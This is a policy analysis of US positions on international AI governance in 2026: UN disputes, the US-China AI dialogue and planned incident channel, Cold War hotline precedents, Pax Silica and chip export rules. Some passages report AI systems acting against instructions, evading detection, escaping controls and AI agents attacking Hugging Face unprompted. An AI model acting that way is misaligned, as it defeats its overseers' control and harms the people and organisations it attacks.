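In America's AI Action Plan, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The broader fear is presumably that other countries would support limits that fall mainly on the United States. Most UN members have no frontier developer, so strict limits would barely affect them. China and Russia would each have a vote and could bargain for the votes of others. The United States would have the most to lose, as the leader in what Trump calls a race. Even a rule that applied equally to everyone might restrain Americans more, if their courts, journalists and whistleblowers exposed cheating that nobody would expose in China.

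Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave this fear some support. In a meeting about safety, he attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly in a "quest for digital hegemony". He saw the American lead as part of the problem. But when leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI shortly before the meeting, neither China nor the United States signed. China had good reason to sign if it saw binding rules mainly as a way to constrain the United States, so it may be about as wary of limits as the United States is.

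The argument is strongest against a body that decides by majority vote, with one vote per state, and weakest against a treaty whose text the United States can reject. The worry that countries would cheat applies to any agreement that limits what they may do, including a bilateral one between the United States and China.

Staying away also has a drawback for the US. The General Assembly appointed its scientific panel over American opposition, and the panel is now at work. Other countries, including US rivals, can go on writing standards and guidelines in the same way without American participation. The 2025 Action Plan seems to reflect this concern, since it told officials to stay in international bodies and argue. *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects to the race itself. It argues that as the finish line approaches, whichever country is in second place has a growing incentive to cripple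 the other's AI programme, by force if necessary.

### Laws that already exist

Trump has said that the Department of Justice could monitor the technology if necessary, and Kratsios told the Council about existing tools against "harmful uses". Both men assumed that the harms of AI are mostly familiar crimes committed by new means. Fraud and hacking, for example, are illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI.

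If that is right, the world needs no new international rules on AI, let alone a global regulator, and few new national ones. That is somewhat at odds with Kratsios's assurance that Americans' representatives would legislate.

Prosecuting harmful uses of AI has two main weaknesses. First, prosecutors act after the damage is done, which is tolerable for fraud but too late for an engineered pandemic. Second, an AI system may cause harm without a user directing it to. Bengio told the Council that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Criminal law usually requires a person with a guilty state of mind, and there may be no such person when AI agents hack a company that nobody told them to attack. The victims can still sue the developer, but only after the harm has occurred.

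The existing law enforcement tools on which Trump and Kratsios rely are already partly international. They include the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a treaty that the United States ratified in 2006 and that each state enforces for itself.

### Warnings that Trump considers overstated

Trump told the UN General Assembly that the people now predicting that AI would "kill us all" had earlier said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. He also linked them to what he calls the "Russia hoax", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. He reasons that nobody should listen to people with a bad record of prediction. The climate comparison does little to support his argument, because climate scientists did not forecast that everyone would die within 12 years, and the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change is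 overwhelming.

Kratsios makes the argument more calmly. In New Delhi he recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). At the Council he spoke of free people "who refuse to be ruled by fear". A careful sceptic could go further than either man and argue that AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, that delay has real drawbacks, and that governments should not hand over lasting powers based on a forecast. This argument counts against any rule aimed at catastrophe, no matter who enforces it, but not against rules about deepfakes or attacks on power grids, where there is already evidence of harm.

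Trump was wrong about who is giving the warnings. Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei called badly managed AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, Associated Press). Both men build and sell the technology. They could still be mistaken, or be exaggerating its power to attract investors. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than testimony. They did limited damage and don't show that a catastrophe is coming, but after July it is hard to call an AI system escaping its controls purely speculative. A risk doesn't have to be likely to justify cheap precautions, such as a warning line between governments.

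### How far the government is of one mind

Some American officials object mainly to unelected regulators, while others argue mainly that the dangers are imaginary, and Trump has varied between the two. Officials in the first group could still accept a treaty, but those in the second have no reason to want one.

In September he promised only to encourage the technology. In November he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." At that month's summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to be careful", according to VOA. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks contradict the suggestion that the warnings are a hoax, but they are consistent with what he told the UN about outside control, because guardrails can be entirely national.

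Bessent, who leads the talks with China, treats AI as a source of shared risks for the two countries. He announced the November understanding on military uses of SI. Neither government put it into a written statement, and each would have to police it for itself. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, has argued that the United States must not fall behind in AI but should keep the ability to intervene. None of these men has called for an international body with powers of its own. They differ over how serious the danger is and how much of it to discuss with foreigners.

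In a column for the news site Semafor, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that AI development speed up without government ground rules. That seems right among America's friends. Even Britain, which like the US had stayed out of the Paris declaration, had moved away from the US position by September 2026, when its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But other governments, including Russia's, agree with the US on the narrower question of who should make the rules.

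The Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton chairs, works mainly on domestic issues. In *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, an article for the conservative site RedState, Christoph (2026) describes its task as reining in AI without weakening the American advantage. By that description, Clayton has to balance domestic rules against the US lead in AI, and international rules matter only if they would affect either.

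Some members of Congress want to go much further than the President. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay doubting that humanity could keep control over machines a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, shared it and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", adding that this could not wait until 2027. A ban passed by Congress would bind companies operating in the United States but not a laboratory in China, so its supporters would eventually need an agreement with Beijing. Other lawmakers have proposed less. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through federal testing. This would also be national law.

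Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs will then be able to call Kratsios and Bessent to testify, and the party will decide which AI bills reach a vote. Trump can veto those bills, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber. The new majority will have even less influence over international agreements, because only the President can negotiate a treaty or send one to the Senate. Congress can urge him to seek an agreement with China or the UN, but it cannot make him sign one.

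## US talks with China and the incident channel

On September 23, 2026, the same day Kratsios warned the Security Council against dialogue that drifts towards global governance, Bessent was finishing four days of talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The two men lead their countries' trade negotiations, and this time they added a session on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Two days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue that dialogue and set up the incident channel.

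Trump could accept both the talks and the incident channel without contradicting what Kratsios told the Council, because each government still decides everything for itself. It is much less certain that the channel will work, since the two governments have published little more than a promise to build it.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and US and Chinese officials held a single round in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Yang Tao, a Chinese diplomat, co-chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Several other Chinese agencies and the US Commerce Department also sent officials, but the ministry's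 list includes nobody from either country's defence department.

Each delegation described the risks it saw and what its government was doing about them. The Chinese delegation also called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. The White House said afterwards that its own officials had complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides announced no joint steps and held no second round before Biden left office.

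The one concrete result of the Biden period came at Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on November 16, 2024, where the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the statement in its own published summary of the meeting. There was no signed agreement, although *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes it as one. The statement created no legal duty and no way to check compliance, but it was precise about which decision it covered.

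Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 seems to have added little on AI. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* lists Boeing aircraft, farm sales, rare earths and Iran among the results, but not AI. The presidents also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which gave their economic officials more regular dealings with each other. By September those officials were also discussing AI, in what a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

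Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. Bessent and He have more influence with their presidents and meet more often, which should make decisions easier to reach. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the work on AI.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House released its fact sheet on the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on September 25. According to the passage on AI quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Washington and Beijing had "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue had already begun, and the next exchange was due by November. The two governments also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which did not exist yet.

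China's foreign ministry described the same two steps on Saturday in nearly the same words, but called the first the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The White House claimed in the fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" as well. Trump made a weaker claim on social media, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese foreign ministry replied, without agreeing to the term, that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could go on discussing the question.

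Washington's term "SI incident" and Beijing's term "AI incident" cover the same systems under the definition of SI that Trump signed on September 29, so the difference in names does no harm for now. But Trump has also asked Kratsios to propose a new definition. If Kratsios narrows it, the US term could cover fewer incidents than the Chinese one, and the two governments would be promising to report different things.

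The two governments also count their meetings differently, though neither starts with Geneva. China's commerce ministry treats the September session as the first round. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US administration saw the talks as beginning in November, although the White House's phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one.

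The two governments differ most over the purpose of the talks. On September 28 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all", and in the same answer asked for the UN to have a central role. Beijing is presenting the bilateral talks as a contribution to global governance, which is very close to the drift that Kratsios had warned about five days earlier. Bessent describes a narrower purpose. Yeni Şafak reports that he wants future rounds to cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Officials can discuss these topics productively without agreeing on what the dialogue is for, but the disagreement would be harder to avoid if they tried to write a joint text.

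### The Shenzhen meeting and what followed

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent set out his expectations for the next stage. He wanted the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. According to EconoTimes, he said the incident channel should allow either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This relies on the country whose company built the model to give the first warning, and does not cover cases in which the victim notices the incident first.

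Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, shortly after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account includes no reply from Trump on the subject.

Bessent gave a more specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The difference matters because the first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, whereas the second would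 be satisfied if a general ordered an invasion and software then picked every target.

No written statement from the meeting contains the understanding, so outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted or whether he would call it an agreement. The Lima statement of 2024 covered a much smaller subject, but anyone could read what both leaders had affirmed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits specify which decisions humans must make. A person who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets has little control over the decision, even though a human is involved.

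In September the two governments had also agreed to hold another round of the dialogue by the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that they set it for November 27 and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or who attended. The US government might count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

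Trump and Xi are likely to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting in a year. What they plan to do about AI there is unclear, and trade may take up most of their time. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce ends on January 10, 2027. On November 25, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, with a rate of 20% for China. China has suspended its ban on selling gallium and several other minerals to American buyers only until January 27. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may end too, because the same officials run both.

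### What a working channel needs

Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into the control network of an American port without orders from anyone in the Chinese government. For a warning to reach the port in time, five steps have to work, the first of them inside China.

The Chinese government must learn of the event from the company. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has parts of such a system. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, in most cases within 15 days. That is far too slow for a warning, and the reports go to the state instead of the federal government. Chinese rules that took effect in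 November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. That is fast enough, but the rules deal mainly with damage to an operator's own network, so they may not cover a company whose agent damages someone else's.

A federal reporting duty would fill the American gap, but it would be a new rule for AI companies. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reports. Without a reporting duty, the President's channel depends on companies voluntarily reporting problems with their own products.

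Officials then need to decide which incidents are serious enough to report to the other country. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. The specialists VOA interviewed gave different thresholds. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

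Triolo's threshold seems better for early warning, because nobody knows in the first hour how much harm an intruding agent will do, and the port needs the warning before its cranes stop. But a threshold that low would also produce many messages about trivial events, and recipients might stop paying attention. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has no reason to report an attack it has ordered, so most warnings would probably concern accidents and criminal attacks.

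The incident channel needs people on duty at all hours in both countries. Bessent and He can negotiate the channel but cannot staff it themselves. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Chinese officials might hesitate to send it sensitive news because the department also enforces the chip restrictions that Beijing resents. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, which requires a route beyond the technical staff.

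The warning must be useful without revealing too much. The port's engineers would want to know which machines the agent has entered, what flaw it used and how to stop it. But the same details would show Americans what a Chinese model can do, and American spies could exploit the flaw elsewhere before anyone repaired it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well the two sides protect such information. They could reduce the problem by agreeing on a fixed form that covers the time, the targets and the countermeasures but not the model's design, though a description of the flaw would still be sensitive.

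Finally, the other side has to answer. If the Americans discover the intrusion first, they will want to ask Beijing whether it is an attack, and they cannot wait for the next round of trade talks. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the proposed hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised this case. The Straits Times quotes him as saying it is unclear how either capital "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". A denial alone would not be very convincing, because an attacker would also deny it. Beijing would be more convincing if it shared logs or shut the agent down while the Americans watched.

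Few details of the incident channel are public. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. By mid-November that question was still open, as were staffing and follow-up. The two governments may have settled more in private, but any reporting duty for companies could not stay secret for long, because the companies would have to know about it.

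### What earlier warning agreements did

The United States and the Soviet Union built several arrangements of this kind during the Cold War, the best known of which is the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum agreeing to connect the capitals by teletype. The memorandum required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it did not define an emergency or oblige either government to send a message.

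The line proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, American aircraft took off towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. LaRoche wants an AI channel for the same purpose, to explain an alarming event before the other side draws the wrong conclusion.

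A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer match for AI accidents. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version would require the government of the AI company's home country to warn the other government and have the company stop its agent.

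The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with the more frequent danger of American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassing each other, which had led to several collisions. The two navies accepted rules against dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks, passed complaints through their attachés, and met every year to review what had gone wrong. The meetings probably contributed a good deal to the agreement's success because the same professionals kept returning to the same practical problems.

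In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. They sent the notices through nuclear risk reduction centres, permanently staffed offices that they had agreed to create in 1987. Each side would soon discover a launch that the other had failed to announce, because early warning satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes. An AI channel lacks this check, since an AI incident can stay hidden for weeks and the company responsible may be the only one that knows about it. Missile tests are also scheduled, so governments can announce them in advance, which they can't do for an AI accident.

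| Arrangement | What calls for a message | Who handles it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as either leader sees it | Terminal staff, for the leaders | Deliver messages promptly to the leader |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could detonate a weapon and risk war | The two governments, by hotline if urgent | Warn at once and try to make the weapon harmless |
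| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Dangerous encounters, and planned activities that endanger ships or aircraft | The two navies | Follow the rules at sea and review incidents every year |
| Missile-launch notification, 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile | Nuclear risk reduction centres | Give at least 24 hours' notice |
| US-China AI channel, agreed in 2026 | An "AI incident" or "SI incident", without a public definition | Not public | Not public |

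China and the United States also have crisis lines, but their record is poorer. In August 2022, China cancelled the two militaries' maritime safety meetings because the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. In both cases, China withheld communication when relations were bad, which is when a warning line is most needed.

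The two countries' record on military communication has improved recently. Their militaries held maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, and a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). CBS News reports that in September the two governments also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Officials building the AI channel could borrow from these talks, which already have regular participants and a set of rules to review. But a military line would not be enough by itself, because private companies run most of the AI agents that might cause trouble.

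### How much more the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reports. He thinks the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position will be wary of any agreement that might preserve the gap.

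Another reason for doubt, according to Werbach, is that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, also have military or intelligence value, and neither country is likely to give them up. This is a strong objection to agreed limits on what each side may build, but a much weaker one to a warning line, which requires neither government to give up a weapon.

People who favour starting small expect little more from talks than McGuire does. The Straits Times reports that Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to allow talks because he is confident in the American lead. If so, a narrower lead could make Trump less willing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic first goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at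 home to reduce them. McGuire grants that dialogue could help both governments understand those risks and build some confidence.

They differ mainly over what a small success would lead to. Sisson believes even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. There is some support for her view in the Cold War, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement. But fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis had made both agreements possible, so the hotline may have contributed little to the treaty.

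McGuire's estimate fits the results from Shenzhen, where the presidents reached an oral understanding but published no rules for the channel. It fits the Lima statement less well, because Biden and Xi affirmed in writing that humans should control nuclear weapons even while Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips. Rivalry over AI therefore does not rule out every written commitment. An agreed list of events that each side must report would be about as narrow as the Lima statement and considerably more useful to the people who run the channel.

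## Alliances and export controls as the US alternative

The Trump administration offers friendly governments a closer arrangement than it has with China. They can join Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on the supply chains behind AI, and buy American chips and models. The administration also uses export licences to control who gets the chips, and no international body takes part in those decisions. These policies are its main alternative to global rules, but they deal mostly with supply and competition with China, and only slightly with the dangers of AI itself.

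### Pax Silica

The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom founded Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", in December 2025. Its architect is Jacob Helberg of the State Department. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories as of August 2026. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the group in a separate joint statement, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

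In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members agree to work together on everything from minerals and energy to data centres and frontier models. They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to act against dumping. They also recognize the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own law. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

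None of this is legally binding, and the declaration sets up no secretariat, voting rule or penalty. At the group's second summit, in June 2026, Helberg called Pax Silica an "action platform" and "not another international bureaucracy", as Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit* reports. He also announced $50 million for a system to speed trusted cargo through Panama. According to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026), the State Department had in March promised a $250 million fund, and the largest project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. Helberg has said the goal is "to make America the arsenal of AI in this century".

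On November 15, ten participants went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out their shared understanding of which technology and infrastructure to protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the announcement, which proposes five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience". That group could discuss AI systems that escape control, but the signatories write mostly about protecting technology from outsiders, so the group may well concentrate on theft and sabotage.

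### The June 2026 declaration

At the June summit, 35 governments, some of them outside Pax Silica, signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Helberg called the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", investment across borders and wider access to computing power, and plan to look for ways to export AI technology together. They do not mention testing models for dangerous abilities or warning one another of incidents. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

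This complicates the American position at the UN. Kratsios told other governments to write their own laws, but in June the State Department asked them to agree on what kind of laws to write. These positions are compatible because the joint statement is not binding. But the UN's dialogue on AI governance cannot bind anybody either, and American officials still call it an overreach. They seem to object less to international discussion of national AI laws than to discussion that they do not lead or that might produce stricter rules.

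### Two American ideas of sovereignty

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under it, groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The packages must comply with US export controls. Helberg has called the programme "the United States’ signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

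The programme fits Kratsios's statement in New Delhi that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology. A country buys an American system, keeps it within its borders and applies its own rules to it. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* sums up the offer as "American companies build the AI stack, you buy it, and it’s yours".

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, published in June 2026, Helberg argued that a country that tries to build its own version of every layer, from computing power to models, will stay a generation behind. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", which Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* explains as the ability to contribute new technologies, whether or not a country can reproduce existing ones. Allies would specialize, for example one in minerals and another in manufacturing or research.

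Both men advise against building everything at home, which is sound advice for most countries, since few could afford to train a frontier model and fewer still could make the chips. But specialization protects a country only if others need what it makes. The Netherlands builds machines that every maker of advanced chips needs, so it has something to withhold if Washington treats it badly. A country that only buys American systems has no such leverage, so Kratsios's word "owning" matters a great deal to it, and how much it really owns depends on the licences.

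### How a chip licence works

Suppose a company in Malaysia wants to buy a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. The seller first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, above the main threshold of 4,800.

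The seller then checks where the chips are going and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, and the buyer may need permission again to pass the chips on later. US law applies even though the chips are made in Taiwan, because it covers some foreign products made with American technology.

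In October 2023, BIS effectively extended the licence requirement beyond China to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes.

Washington can also loosen the controls when it chooses. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable successor to the H100, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The next month BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review applications case by case. It also capped shipments to China at half of what the maker sold to American customers. The revenue share suggests that the government does not regard the chips purely as a security threat. Other countries had no vote on the decision, although a better-equipped China affects their security too.

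### From the diffusion rule to the November 2026 rule

Shortly before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. The rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access and gave none to countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. It set national caps on computing power for dozens of others, including India, Israel and Poland, though approved companies could exceed them.

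In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration kept the older controls, including licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally repealed the rule on November 16, 2026. The repeal also ended a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

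On the same day, BIS replaced it with a narrower rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other restricted countries. At 16,000 TPP per chip, that is 750 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands that developers use to train frontier models. The limit still applies when operators spread the work over several linked sites or customers rent through an intermediary.

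BIS also added five countries where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that US-headquartered recipients there are exempt if they report monthly. The table combines Katten's account with the description of the older rules in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

| Who receives or rents the chips | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
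|---|---|---|
| Companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another restricted country, wherever they operate | Licence to buy | Licence to buy |
| Buyers in about 40 countries already on the list | Licence | Licence |
| Buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Usually no licence | Licence, unless the recipient has US headquarters and reports monthly |
| Data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries | No general licence rule for such rentals | Licence |

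Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Other law firms list only the other five countries, probably because the Emirates already needed licences under the older rules.

The rule also covers chips already in foreign data centres. An owner that starts renting them out above the limit must get American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Commerce may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

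BIS already does much of what a world licensing body would do for computing power. It decides case by case, demands records from companies abroad and can cut off those that disobey. But it answers to a single government, and in these cases it mainly considers who the customer is. A company in Texas or London can train a dangerous model without applying for anything. The rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because the company and its chips were American.

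### The order to Anthropic

A data centre can keep using the chips it has after Washington stops further sales, but customers of a model that runs on the developer's own servers can lose access at once. In June 2026 the US government showed that it was willing to cut them off. Kerry (2026) writes that the administration directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a Brookings Institution commentary titled *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

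Taken literally, "foreign nationals" would include citizens of Britain and Japan, both founders of Pax Silica, and foreign engineers working in California. Kerry argues that the order damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI when other governments were already frustrated with American technology companies. He wrote this on July 1, too early to judge how long the damage would last.

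The government may have had a good security reason, since the most capable models can help attackers break into networks. But a foreign hospital or bank that relied on one of the models would have had the same problem whatever the reason. It could protect itself by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Some of the best of these are Chinese, so orders of this kind may send customers to China, the competitor Washington most wants to keep out.

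### How freely partners can choose

American officials can fairly say they have forced nobody to join. Partners sign non-binding texts, keep their own laws and gain access to some of the best systems in the world. Every country also has the right to decide what it exports. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as an opportunity for European business. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, as saying that true technological sovereignty "is not built in isolation".

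But non-binding texts also leave the US free to restrict its partners. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, and the next day BIS added Singapore to the list of countries that need licences. Israel also signed, but according to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify for "authorized" status under the same rule. Designers without a separate approval face immediate disruption. Neither country can enforce the promise that partners would "endeavor" to share technology.

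The exemption for American companies makes the dependence worse. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can import chips by filing monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. The Malaysian government can regulate both companies, but it can't give the Malaysian one equal access to the chips.

Washington has also tried to limit its partners' alternatives. In May 2025, BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's, risked violating American export rules. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, the letter urged them to "choose deliberately" and described Pax Silica as incompatible with rival initiatives. Its obvious target was the AI organization that China had launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organization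 and Pax Silica. The State Department would not comment on the draft, and Reuters could not determine when it would be sent. If officials sent it in that form, the claim that partners choose freely would be much harder to defend.

China has complained about groups like this for years. Its diplomats often accuse Washington of forming exclusive "small circles", and in 2023 Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. After the leak, Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* quoted Li Yong, a Chinese trade specialist, who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market.

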